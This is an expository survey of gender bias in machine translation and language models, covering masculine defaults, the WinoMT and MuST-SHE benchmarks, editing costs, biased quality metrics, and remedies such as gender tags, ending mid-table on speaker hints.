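# Reducing gender bias in translation systems and language models: gender tags, added context, debiased word embeddings and balanced fine-tuning

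## How gender goes wrong in machine translation and language models

Gender bias in machine translation is the systematic tendency of translation systems to give people the wrong grammatical gender, or the stereotyped one. It arises because some languages require speakers to specify gender where others don't. An English speaker can say "I am happy" without revealing their gender, but a French speaker has to choose between the masculine "heureux" and the feminine "heureuse". *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) opens with this example. Translating "the doctor" into Spanish requires the same choice, between "el médico" and "la médica". The system therefore has to give the translation (the target) a gender that the original text (the source) may not specify. It usually uses the masculine, except for occupations that people associate with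 women, such as nursing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show much the same pattern.

In *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages by how they express gender. Finnish and Turkish barely mark it outside words like "sister". English marks it on pronouns and a few nouns. Grammatical-gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic mark it on nouns, articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs. "He is a good friend" and "she is a good friend" are the same sentence in Turkish, while in Spanish every word except the verb changes with the friend's gender. Errors are concentrated in translation from languages that mark gender less into languages that mark it more. These errors also create extra work for the people they misgender. For example, a woman who uses machine translation for her own biography has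 to find and correct the masculine forms herself.

### Three cases

Systems go wrong in three situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Translation systems sometimes get a person's gender wrong even when the sentence makes it clear. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" and "the doctor" refer to the same person (linguists call this coreference), so the doctor is a woman. A biased Spanish translation nevertheless has the masculine "el doctor" and the feminine "la enfermera". In another example, a janitor dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate used the masculine "el panadero" for the baker but the feminine "ella" for the pronoun, so the Spanish contradicted itself. Adding "pretty" before "baker" changed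 the translation to the feminine "la panadera", although the pronoun already showed that the baker was a woman and "pretty" does not determine gender.

Newer systems still make this mistake. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate two English sentences into Italian in July 2026. The sentences differed only in whether a housekeeper was "he" or "she", but ChatGPT used the feminine form, "la governante", in both translations.

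In other cases, the sentence doesn't indicate a person's gender, but information outside it does. For example, records show that a member of the European Parliament who said "I am happy that…" is a woman, but a system that Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained without speaker information used the masculine "je suis heureux". The information may also be elsewhere in the same document. Savoldi and colleagues recount that the historian of science Londa Schiebinger criticised translation systems in 2014 for defaulting to the masculine, after running one of her own interviews through a commercial system. The translation repeatedly used "he" for her, although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman.

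Other texts give no indication of a person's gender. The Finnish pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she". Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) report in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* that in February 2025 DeepL and Google Translate turned a Finnish pair of sentences about a doctor and a nurse into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and translators into five grammatical-gender languages had to make the character a man or a woman. No single choice of this kind is an error. The bias shows only in the pattern over many choices, and people disagree about what a fair system should do instead.

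*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) examined how OPUS-MT, a family of open translation models, translated "mechanic" in sentences that differed in the pronoun. When the pronoun was masculine or ambiguous, the models produced only masculine nouns in Spanish, French, Russian and Ukrainian. When it was feminine, they produced a mixture of masculine and feminine forms, except in Russian, where they produced no feminine forms.

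### How a model arrives at a gender

A neural translation model first splits the source text into word pieces. It keeps common words whole and breaks rare ones into fragments, so that the vocabulary stays manageable. The model represents each piece with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that it learns from text. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

The part called the encoder reads the source. It revises the vector of each piece in the light of the other pieces, so that the vector for "doctor" can take up something from a "her" further on. The decoder then writes the target one piece at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each piece in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has already written. For a source x and a translation made of pieces y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole is a product:

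P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

The system still has to pick one translation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable piece at each step. Beam search, the usual method in this literature, keeps several partial translations as it goes and returns the one with the highest overall probability. In Italian, French and Spanish the article normally comes before the noun, so the decoder in effect fixes the gender when it writes "el" or "la". Manna and colleagues found that the noun agreed with the article in 97 to 100% of outputs from three language models tuned for translation.

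During training, developers feed the model millions of sentences with their human translations, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model to make the human translations slightly more probable. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a working model with a smaller, chosen dataset.

A general-purpose language model is a large decoder, usually without a separate encoder. It learns to predict the next piece of text from ordinary writing, most of it not paired with any translation. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions and good responses. Translation becomes one of its many tasks, and the source text is part of the prompt. Such a model can also read far more text at once than a typical translation model. In the 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues compare a limit of about 512 pieces of text in a typical translation model with up to two million in a language model of the time, enough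 to include a gender cue from many pages back.

Both kinds of model still work by calculating probabilities, though, so bias can enter in the same way. In the literature review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) cite a finding that a language model gave "He is doctor" a higher probability than "She is doctor". The change of design has not solved the problem in translation either. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested English-to-Italian translation on WinoMT, a standard set of sentences about people in various occupations. TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, got the gender right in 58.6% of the sentences, compared with 60.9% for the older encoder-decoder model mBART.

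### Why the default is masculine

The most obvious cause is the training text. Men produced about two thirds of the sentences in the parliamentary proceedings used to train many systems, and a model with no other evidence about a speaker will favour the form that was most common in its training data. Grammar adds to the imbalance. In Spanish or French the masculine is also used for mixed groups and for people in general, so it appears even where no particular man is meant. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), which tested current systems on Basque, attributes their masculine default to both the frequency of the masculine and its grammatical status. English has a milder masculine default, in that writers specify a person's gender more often for women than for men. One corpus search that Savoldi and colleagues cite in the 2021 survey found 155 phrases like "woman doctor" or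 "lady doctor" and 14 of "male doctor".

Splitting words into pieces may make gender errors worse. Many feminine nouns are longer than their masculine counterparts, as with German "Lehrerin" and "Lehrer", and rare words break into more pieces. The 2025 review links this splitting of under-represented forms to poorer performance.

Stereotyped choices also come from the training text. If "nurse" often appears near "she" there, "nurse" raises the probability of a feminine form whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The resulting translations can be more skewed than the workforce itself. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations into simple sentences in 12 languages with gender-neutral pronouns and had Google Translate render them in English. Masculine pronouns came out much more often than US employment figures would predict.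 US figures are an odd benchmark for a sentence in Hungarian or Yoruba, but Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used statistics from the countries of both the source and the target language, and added a survey of how Hungarians perceive each job. They found bias against both genders, though far more often against women. Google Translate's choices were closer to the perceptions than to the statistics. This is roughly what one should expect of a system that learns from what people write, since people don't mention men and women in each job in proportion to their actual numbers.

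A model's output can also be more skewed than its training data. Suppose that 70 of every 100 training examples translate "engineer" as masculine, and that the model learns this proportion perfectly, giving the masculine form a probability of 0.7. A system that always outputs the most probable form will then use the masculine every time. The extra skew comes from how the system chooses its output, since the model learned the proportion correctly.

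The best-known measurement of such amplification comes from image labelling. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on pictures of activities. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but in only 16% of the model's predictions.

*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling, which draws each piece of the output at random in proportion to its probability. Translating from German, the sampled output recovered 35% of the instances of "she" in the human translations, against 4% for beam search. That gap overstates the effect of beam search, because the researchers used a barely trained model for beam search and a fully trained one for sampling, to bring both outputs to the same BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation). A cleaner comparison,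 using fully trained models, pointed the same way, with beam search favouring whichever pronoun was more frequent. Into English that was the masculine. Into German it was "sie", which is common because it means "they" and "you" as well as "she". Beam search therefore favours frequent pronouns regardless of gender, and usually favours the masculine because it is usually more frequent. Sampling is not an easy fix, since it lowered the fully trained model's score by 14 BLEU points.

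Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) had more success by changing the search. In *First the Worst*, they made beam search keep translations with different genders among its candidates, then used gender cues from the source to help choose between them. Accuracy on WinoMT rose strongly for three language pairs without retraining, which suggests that the model could often produce the correct form but the original search didn't select it.

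With a default of this kind, a model needs evidence to choose a feminine form but will use a masculine one without it. Manna and colleagues showed this inside language models by switching off attention heads, the small units that carry information from one word to another. They chose the heads that drew most on the pronoun. When TowerInstruct translated into Italian, switching off four of its 1,024 heads flipped 74.3% of the correct feminine choices to masculine, but only 9.5% of the correct masculine choices to feminine. Switching off heads at random changed almost nothing. In the newer TowerPlus, switching off seven heads flipped 27.2% and 0.6% respectively. The experiment does not prove that the models make no use of "he", because masculine cues may travel by a more diffuse route that it left alone. It does show that the models can usually get masculine forms right without the heads that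 feminine forms depend on.

A model can therefore become better at using cues and still keep its default. The same researchers measured both. When translating into Spanish, TowerPlus changed the noun correctly with the pronoun in 87.0% of sentence pairs, compared with 20.4% for the model it was built from. When "they" replaced "he" or "she", 92.8% of TowerPlus's gendered translations were masculine, up from 87.4% for the original model. For GemmaX2, which was built from the same model, the masculine share fell to 73.4%. Tuning for translation improved the use of cues in every model they tried, but its effect on the default varied. Across all the models and four target languages, the masculine share without a cue was between 69% and 93%. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, reports that both systems it evaluated also translated people of unstated gender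 as men far more often than as women.

### Four ways to intervene

Researchers have mostly tried to correct these problems with gender tags, added context, debiased word embeddings and balanced fine-tuning. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey groups all four as changes to the model or its training, and separates them from fixes applied outside the model, such as a program that rewrites masculine forms as feminine ones after translation.

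Tags and context add information to the input. A gender tag is a symbol that states the gender of the speaker or of a person in the sentence. Added context is neighbouring text, often just the previous sentence. Either can help when the gender is recorded somewhere but missing from the system's input. If nobody knows the gender, there is no information about it for either method to add.

Debiasing removes gender information from word embeddings. Developers alter the vectors so that "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", hoping that the translation will then follow the pronoun in the sentence. One concern is that this cannot supply a gender when the sentence doesn't give one. A decoder that must write "el" or "la" will still write one of them, and the rest of the network has learned from the same skewed text as the embeddings.

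Balanced fine-tuning changes the model's learned probabilities by training it further on data in which men and women appear equally often, or in which each occupation occurs with both genders. This somewhat reduces the model's bias toward the masculine form, and does so more directly than the other three methods. It also carries a risk that the others largely avoid, because any change to a trained model can make it worse at things it already did well.

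## How gender errors in translation are measured

Most scores for machine translation compare a system's output with a human translation of the same text (the reference). Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced the best known of them, BLEU. It counts how many of the output's words also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as:

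BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. The counts cover the whole test set, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

This makes BLEU a poor detector of gender errors. Suppose that every sentence in a test set has 20 words, and that a system reproduces the reference except in every tenth sentence, where it gives one word a masculine ending instead of a feminine one. In each group of ten sentences, 199 of 200 single words match, as do 188 of 190 pairs, 177 of 180 triples and 166 of 170 sequences of four. The BLEU score is 98.6, only 1.4 points below the maximum, although the system has misgendered someone in a tenth of its sentences. A harmless synonym in the same place would lower the score by the same amount. If the system had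 a more typical score of 30, the same gender errors would lower it by well under a point, because many of the sequences around the wrong word would have failed to match anyway.

Savoldi and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey that ordinary test sets also often have the same surplus of masculine forms as the training data, so a system that defaults to the masculine gets credit for it.

### WinoMT

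Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT to count gender errors directly. They joined two English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias, which other researchers had written to find out whether programs match pronouns to people by stereotype. Each of the 3,888 sentences names two people by their roles, usually occupations, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, such as the doctor who asks the nurse to help "her". The test has four steps:

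1. The system translates every sentence into a grammatical-gender language such as Spanish.
2. An alignment program, which learns from the translations themselves which words correspond, finds the Spanish words for "the doctor".
3. A program for analysing Spanish grammar reads the gender of those words. In Arabic, a single letter that marks the feminine is enough.
4. The researchers compare this gender with the one that the English pronoun gives.

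No step needs a human translation, so anyone can run the test on a new system. It yields three measures. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the person has the right gender. The gender gap, written ΔG, is the score for masculine forms minus the score for feminine forms. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

For the masculine, precision is the share of people translated as men who really are men, and recall is the share of men translated as men. The stereotype gap, ΔS, is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones, classified using US employment statistics. Stanovsky and colleagues describe this as a difference in F1 too, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, notes that their published code uses accuracy.

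A system has to do well on all three measures. According to the WinoMT paper, the main person is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and of neutral gender in 240. (In the paper's columns, the male and female totals are swapped, but this makes no practical difference.) A system that always writes the masculine is therefore right in 1,826 of 3,888 sentences, or 47%. Its masculine precision is 0.47 and its masculine recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 64, against 0 for the feminine. Yet its stereotype gap is zero, because it gets female nurses wrong as often as female doctors. A system that always follows the stereotype would also be right about 47% of the time, but it would have a large stereotype gap and almost no gap between masculine and feminine F1.

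| System | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine (hypothetical) | 47 | 64 | 0 |
| Always the stereotype (hypothetical) | 47 | about 0 | 100 |
| SYSTRAN, English to Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |
| Amazon Translate, English to Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| Microsoft Translator, English to German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |

The last three rows are results from 2019. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations almost always defaulted to the masculine, while Amazon's Hebrew translations relied heavily on stereotypes, yet their accuracy was nearly the same. Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate and did equally well for men and women on average, but they were still much better when the person's gender fitted the stereotype for the occupation.

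A higher WinoMT score doesn't by itself show that a system has learned to use the pronoun. When Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before all the women in the test and "handsome" before all the men, Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The system improved by using a second stereotype, about which adjectives describe women and which describe men.

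To check the automatic steps, native speakers judged the gender in 100 translations for each system and language. They agreed with the program in 87% of cases on average, and with each other in 90%. Some of the program's errors occur because French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides the gender, and because Hebrew written without vowel marks spells the male and female "baker" identically. This noise is small compared with the largest gaps in the table, but it makes a difference of a point or two between systems hard to interpret.

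The sentences are a bigger limitation. They are artificial and follow a few patterns, and a developer could easily tune a system to them. Savoldi and colleagues add in the 2025 review that the sentences can be read in more than one way ("her" could in principle refer to a third person). The original test also labels only one of the two people in each sentence, though a later extension labels both.

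### Natural sentences and newer tests

MuST-SHE, a widely used test set, is drawn from TED talks and has about 1,000 examples each for translation from English into French, Italian and Spanish. Some examples are about the speaker, as in "I was born in Mumbai", and only the recording or outside knowledge gives the speaker's gender. Others contain the cue in the sentence, as in "My mum was born in Mumbai". Annotators marked every gendered word in the translations, so the test covers verbs and adjectives as well as job titles.

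MT-GenEval uses sentences from Wikipedia and covers eight target languages. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. In one, each English sentence has a masculine and a feminine version, such as "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic" and the same sentence with "his". In the other, the sentence doesn't indicate gender, but the one before it does. Professional translators wrote a masculine and a feminine translation that differ only in the gendered words. A program can then check a system's output for words that appear in only one of the two translations.

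Natural sentences show how often a system gets gender wrong in realistic text. But both sets treat all gendered words alike, so unlike WinoMT, they can't distinguish stereotyping from a general masculine default. Minimal pairs provide some of the control of the artificial tests by changing only the gender cue and checking whether the translation changes with it.

Kappl recently translated part of WinoMT into German, where the noun itself gives the gender, so "die Managerin" can only be a woman. Google Translate still translated it into Spanish as the masculine "el gerente". On the 288 German sentences, Google Translate's accuracy was 66.8% into Spanish and 42.7% into Russian. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model, did better than all five translation services in every language, with 95.8% into Spanish but only 55.4% into Russian. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because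 the alignment program often failed on German sentence structure and the test counts a gender that can't be determined as an error.

In Basque even the pronouns are neutral, so the source gives no correct gender to check a translation against. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* compares the translations of 1,827 Basque sentences with local employment statistics. Among the 15 systems, GPT-5's choices in Spanish followed the statistics most closely, with a correlation of 0.49, against 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. For housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, the systems used the masculine about 24 times as often as the share of men in the job would imply. Still, a high correlation is a doubtful goal, since a system can achieve it by giving every occupation the gender of its majority.

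The same researchers also tested translation into Basque, using masculine and feminine versions of Spanish and English sentences. Overall quality scores for the two versions were mostly similar, as one would expect when the target language does not require a choice of gender.

### What the errors cost people

All of these tests measure extrinsic bias, meaning bias in what a model does in a task such as translation. Intrinsic bias is bias in the model's internal representations. Researchers look for it with methods such as association tests on word embeddings. Many also count StereoSet and similar tests, which compare the probabilities of stereotyped and other sentences, as tests of intrinsic bias. The two kinds of bias don't always match, since a model may have a skewed association that rarely affects its output. Extrinsic scores measure only the output, not how an error affects the person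 who has to deal with it.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured that cost. They used Google Translate to translate six samples of 250 English sentences from MT-GenEval and MuST-SHE into Italian, Spanish or German, and asked 88 people to correct the results. For each sentence, one participant made sure the translation referred to a woman and another made sure it referred to a man. Every participant did both kinds of correction equally often, in varying order, and nobody saw the same output twice. This way, differences in speed between people could not be mistaken for an effect of gender.

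Correcting a sample took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes for feminine sentences and 1 hour 8 minutes for masculine ones. Participants changed 221 of the 250 feminine sentences and 64 of the masculine ones, and made about 3.2 times as many edits per word in the feminine sentences.

Much of this follows from the masculine default. If the English leaves the gender open and the system writes the masculine, only the feminine version needs correcting. The sample in which the English did state the gender is therefore more informative. Google Translate had the information it needed there, but correcting the feminine version still took 36% more time and 58% more edits than the masculine one.

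Professional translators corrected five of the samples, and high-school students corrected the sixth. The students changed almost nothing except gendered words, and they needed 2 hours 8 minutes for the feminine version and 29 minutes for the masculine. The professionals also polished the text more generally, which probably made the relative difference between their feminine and masculine times smaller.

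The study also estimated the cost of the extra editing. If translators charge by the amount of editing, 5,629 words of Italian would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. The exact difference depends on the price list, because the average feminine text needed 10.9 edits per 100 words, just over the threshold of 10 at which the assumed rate goes up. If translators charge a flat rate per word, the customer pays the same for both and the translator does the extra work unpaid.

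Automatic scores hardly reflected these differences in editing effort. For each sentence, the researchers compared the gap in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions with the gap in editing. The correlation should be negative, since a higher BLEU score means less to correct, but it was only −0.19 for the number of edits and −0.18 for time. A test that reports a small gap in BLEU may therefore miss a large difference in work. The editing times don't apply to all translation, though, because every sentence in the study mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to express, which is typical of biographies and CVs but not of most texts.

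### Bias in the quality metrics

Many newer metrics are neural models that estimate the quality of a translation from the source and the output, without a reference translation. Researchers call this quality estimation. Developers use these metrics to evaluate systems, filter training data and choose among candidate translations, so any bias in them can spread to the translations that systems produce.

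Zaranis and colleagues tested 11 such metrics on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. When the source left the gender open, most metrics scored the masculine version higher. When the source sentence stated the gender, most metrics picked the wrong version more often for women than for men. CometKiwi 22, a widely used metric, was wrong in 11% of cases, with 1.7 times as many errors for women as for men. When the gender cue was in the previous sentence, adding a translation of that sentence reduced CometKiwi 22's error rate from 28% to 19%, but nearly all of the improvement was for men, and it then made 6.7 times as many errors for women as for men.

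Some metrics only appeared fair. The language model Mistral 7B, used as a judge, showed little bias because it rarely distinguished the right gender from the wrong one. It gave both the same score in 85% of these cases with a cue in the previous sentence.

The differences in score are usually small, but a cut-off can magnify their effect. With one metric and a typical quality threshold, a filter for English-Italian training data would keep 75% of the masculine sentences and 63% of the equally good feminine ones. Filtering data this way would add to the imbalance that causes the masculine default. The effect was weaker when metrics were used to choose among candidate translations, and it depended on the metric. CometKiwi 22 slightly increased the masculine surplus in TowerInstruct's translations, while a larger model from the same family slightly reduced it.

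Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, with ten metrics and 33 language pairs. A language model wrote the masculine and feminine translations. All ten metrics scored the two versions differently, mostly in favour of the masculine. The preference was strongest for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber, and it reversed for midwives, childcare workers and fashion models. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The paper reports each gap as a percentage of the metric's range, but one metric's average gap is 104%. A gap can't be larger than the range, so the percentages can't be exactly what the paper describes.

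*FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects for gender bias in these metrics. It creates versions of a translation with the gender changed and scores them all. The more the scores favour one gender without good reason, the more weight it gives to a language model instructed to judge gender fairly. For Spanish translations of sentences that leave gender open, this raised the ratio of feminine to masculine scores from 0.983 to 0.995, where 1 is equal treatment. Without such a correction, a remedy that makes a translation system use more feminine forms can slightly lower its score, even if every form is correct.

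### Why the methods cannot simply be ranked

It would be convenient to put gender tags, added context, debiased embeddings and balanced fine-tuning in order of effectiveness. The 2021 survey lists the test behind each, and they don't line up:

| Method | Test | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gender tag for a whole sentence | Parliamentary proceedings or film subtitles | Translation quality, including forms that refer to the speaker |
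| Gender tags on individual words | WinoMT or an expanded version | Gender of a person named by role |
| Added context | WinoMT | Gender of a person named by role |
| Debiased word embeddings | Occupations test | Gender of the word "friend" |
| Balanced fine-tuning | WinoMT | Gender of a person named by role |

The Occupations test consists of 1,000 sentences of the form "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as a…" and checks whether the Spanish translation uses "amigo" or "amiga". This is much easier than WinoMT because each sentence mentions only one person besides the speaker. Tags for the speaker's gender solve a problem that WinoMT doesn't test.

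Even two WinoMT scores may not be comparable, because they depend on the target language and on the system the researchers started with. In 2019, Google Translate's scores ranged from 37.7% in Russian to 63.6% in French, a larger difference than many remedies could produce.

The 2025 review covers 133 papers, of which 51 (38%) propose a way to reduce the bias. It finds "no clear winner" among the proposals, because researchers test each one on a benchmark for the particular problem it addresses, or in only a few languages. Ten of the proposals train a system on specially prepared data, nine fine-tune one, ten rewrite the output afterwards, and the rest take other approaches. The evidence is also narrow. Researchers worked with single sentences in 118 of the 133 papers and included large language models in only 22. English to German, the most studied pair, was included in 58. The most useful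 comparison in this literature is usually between a system with a given remedy and the same system without it.

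## Telling the system the speaker's gender

The most direct way to tell a translation system the speaker's gender is to put a tag in front of the sentence. If a woman says "I am happy", the system receives "FEMALE I am happy". This tag applies to the whole sentence, whereas other gender tags attach to single words or form part of a chatbot's instructions.

A system that has never seen such a tag would probably treat it as an ordinary word and try to translate it. Developers therefore add tags to the training sentences too. The model gives "FEMALE" an embedding, as it does any other word, and training adjusts the model until the tag makes "heureuse" more probable than "heureux". Researchers had already used tags to select the target language in multilingual systems and to choose between polite and informal German.

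The probabilities show why this should work. Without a tag, the model in effect averages over the people who might have said the sentence x:

P(heureux | x) = P(man | x) × P(heureux | x, man) + P(woman | x) × P(heureux | x, woman)

Suppose men spoke two thirds of the sentences like "I am happy" in the training data, and the translations always had the right form. The probability of "heureux" is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, which is enough for the system to use it for everyone. With a tag, the system uses only the probability for the speaker's gender, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, so it no longer matters that most speakers were men. The tag also affects any other word that is more common in the translated speech of one gender, even if the word is unrelated to grammatical agreement.

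### Tags in parliamentary speeches

Vanmassenhove and colleagues built the first neural translation systems of this kind. They used Europarl, the translated proceedings of the European Parliament, because its files name the speaker of each paragraph. They matched the names to a list of members' genders compiled for *Personalized Machine Translation* (Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues, 2016), which used an older type of translation system. This gave 1.44 million English-French sentence pairs with a known speaker, 67% of them spoken by men.

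They then trained two systems for each of ten language pairs. One received the plain English sentences, and the other received the same sentences with FEMALE or MALE in front, both in training and in use. These are the BLEU scores on 2,000 randomly chosen sentences per language pair, with an asterisk for statistically significant changes:

| English into | Agreement with the speaker? | Untagged | Tagged | Change |
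|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Yes | 37.82 | 39.26 | +1.44* |
| Italian | Yes | 31.46 | 31.75 | +0.29* |
| Portuguese | Yes | 36.11 | 36.33 | +0.22 |
| Greek | Yes | 31.38 | 31.54 | +0.16 |
| Spanish | Yes | 42.47 | 42.28 | −0.19 |
| Danish | No | 36.69 | 37.00 | +0.31* |
| Dutch | No | 28.35 | 28.22 | −0.13 |
| German | No | 28.28 | 28.05 | −0.23 |
| Swedish | No | 35.42 | 35.19 | −0.23 |
| Finnish | No | 21.82 | 21.35 | −0.47* |

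In the first five languages, adjectives and sometimes verbs agree with the speaker's gender. The researchers included the other five in case men and women also choose different words. Those five are a useful control because the tag can't correct any agreement there, yet their scores still changed by between −0.47 and +0.31. The changes for Italian, Portuguese, Greek and Spanish fall within that range, so French is the only language with a clear gain.

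### What the French gain consists of

If the French system improved because it stopped using masculine forms such as "heureux" for women, the gain should be concentrated in sentences in which women refer to themselves. Men should gain little, since a system with a masculine default already gets most of their forms right.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues tested this with four more sets of French translations. On women's sentences containing "I", the score rose 1.25 points, from 37.32 to 38.57. That is less than the 1.44-point gain on the general test set, where most sentences probably involve no agreement with the speaker. Men's sentences gained 1.13 points and women's 1.22. Men's sentences containing "I" gained only 0.66 points, about half the gain for women's sentences containing "I", and this is the best sign of an effect on agreement. The 0.6-point difference roughly indicates what better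 agreement contributed, though the sets contain different sentences and some of the difference may be chance.

The tag changed both gender agreement and word choice in the translations. It corrected "je suis heureux" to "je suis heureuse" for a woman, and "vice-présidente" to "vice-président" for a man. In another sentence, the tagged system still used the masculine "embarrassé" for a woman. It also chose different words, such as "je pense que" instead of "je crois que" for "I think that", or "plusieurs remarques" instead of "un nombre de commentaires". These choices raised the BLEU score because they matched the human translation, although both versions were correct.

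*Gender in Danger?* (2020) draws the general conclusion that a gain in BLEU can't safely be credited to better control of gender. A direct count of gendered words is more informative. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, made such a count for systems that translate recorded speech without first transcribing it. They fine-tuned a system on TED talks with a tag for the speaker's gender, placed at the start of the output instead of the input. They also fine-tuned two separate models, one on women's talks and one on men's. For the test they used the part of MuST-SHE in which gender depends only on the speaker:

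| System | BLEU | Feminine forms correct (%) | Masculine forms correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, no gender information | 27.51 | 33.6 | 80.5 |
| Italian, tag | 26.17 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Italian, separate models | 27.79 | 79.8 | 95.1 |
| French, no gender information | 34.25 | 32.3 | 79.6 |
| French, tag | 34.13 | 65.8 | 75.0 |
| French, separate models | 34.61 | 79.3 | 93.8 |

The tag doubled the accuracy of feminine forms, measured only on the words that the system produced, which were a little over half of those marked in the test. BLEU stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is possible because fewer than 3% of the words in the test depended on the speaker's gender. The BLEU scores in the parliamentary experiment, flat for Spanish and higher for French, therefore don't prove whether the tag worked there.

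The tag also made masculine forms less accurate, especially in Italian. Gaido and colleagues suggest that this happened because the tags' embeddings started from random values, which disturbed the model's existing bias toward masculine forms. The separate models avoided the problem and were better for both genders, but a developer has to train and maintain two models, and neither can learn from the other gender's data during fine-tuning.

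### Whether tags teach a stereotyped style

The change from "crois" to "pense" may reflect a pattern in the training data. "Crois" was the 303rd most frequent word in the French versions of men's speeches and the 373rd in women's, while "pense" had nearly the same rank in both. "Croire" also expresses more confidence than "penser". A system with this tag may therefore make a woman sound less sure of herself than a man who said the same thing in English.

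Some researchers would say that a translation should preserve gendered style. Rabinovich and colleagues found that a program could identify an author's gender more easily from the original text than from a human or machine translation, and they adapted translation systems to retain more of this signal. But a gender tag makes the system translate a woman's words in the style of the average woman in the training data, even if she is unusually blunt.

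Vanmassenhove (2019), in *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, is more critical of the changed word choice than the original paper, calling it an arguably undesired side effect. The thesis also reviews the mixed evidence on whether men and women write differently. Several studies found that women use less assertive language, but a large study of social media found them slightly more assertive than men. Programs that guess an author's gender do well on the kind of text they trained on and much worse on other kinds. Vanmassenhove's team won a competition to identify an author's gender in Dutch texts of an unfamiliar kind with an accuracy of only 53% to 58%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

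The seriousness of the problem in practice is hard to judge because Vanmassenhove and colleagues give a few examples and word frequencies, but didn't translate the same sentences with both tags and count the differences that grammar doesn't require. An earlier experiment by Bawden and colleagues (2016), described in the thesis, suggests that the effect is common. They adapted an older type of translation system to the speaker's gender, which raised its score on women's speech by 1.09 BLEU points, and found that the gain came from word choice, not from agreement.

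Some changes of vocabulary are needed to get the gender right, though. *MTCue* (2023) gives the example of a woman who says "I just didn't want you to think you had to marry me". Polish has one expression for marrying a wife and another for marrying a husband, so the right one depends on the speaker's gender. The ordinary system used the wrong expression, while a system given written information about the speaker and the situation produced the right one. A rule that a tag may change only word endings would also prevent this correction.

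### A hint in plain words

Tags require training, so someone who only has access to a finished commercial system can't use them. In *Filling Gender & Number Gaps in Neural Machine Translation*, Moryossef, Aharoni and Goldberg (2019) instead put a short phrase such as "She said to them:" before the sentence, translated both together and removed the translated phrase. In "She said to them: I love you", "I" and "she" are the same person, so a system that can follow such links can choose the feminine. The colon keeps the phrase grammatically separate. The translation kept this structure in 99.8% of their examples, which made the phrase easy to remove.

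Both the tag and the hint give the speaker's gender, but a model has to learn what the tag means from labelled training data, whereas it can interpret the hint using its existing knowledge of English. The hint can also describe the listeners. The word "them" indicates that there are several, which matters when translating into languages where "you" has different singular and plural forms.

Moryossef and colleagues tested the method on Google Translate with 1,244 sentences from a show by the comedian Sarah Silverman, who was speaking to an audience. They compared the Hebrew output with the Hebrew subtitles. Hebrew verbs agree with their subject in gender, so even "I work" has a masculine and a feminine translation. Without any hint, the BLEU score was 18.67. The scores with a hint were as follows:

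| Hint | Without a listener | With "to them" |
|---|---|---|
| "He said" | 19.20 | 19.50 |
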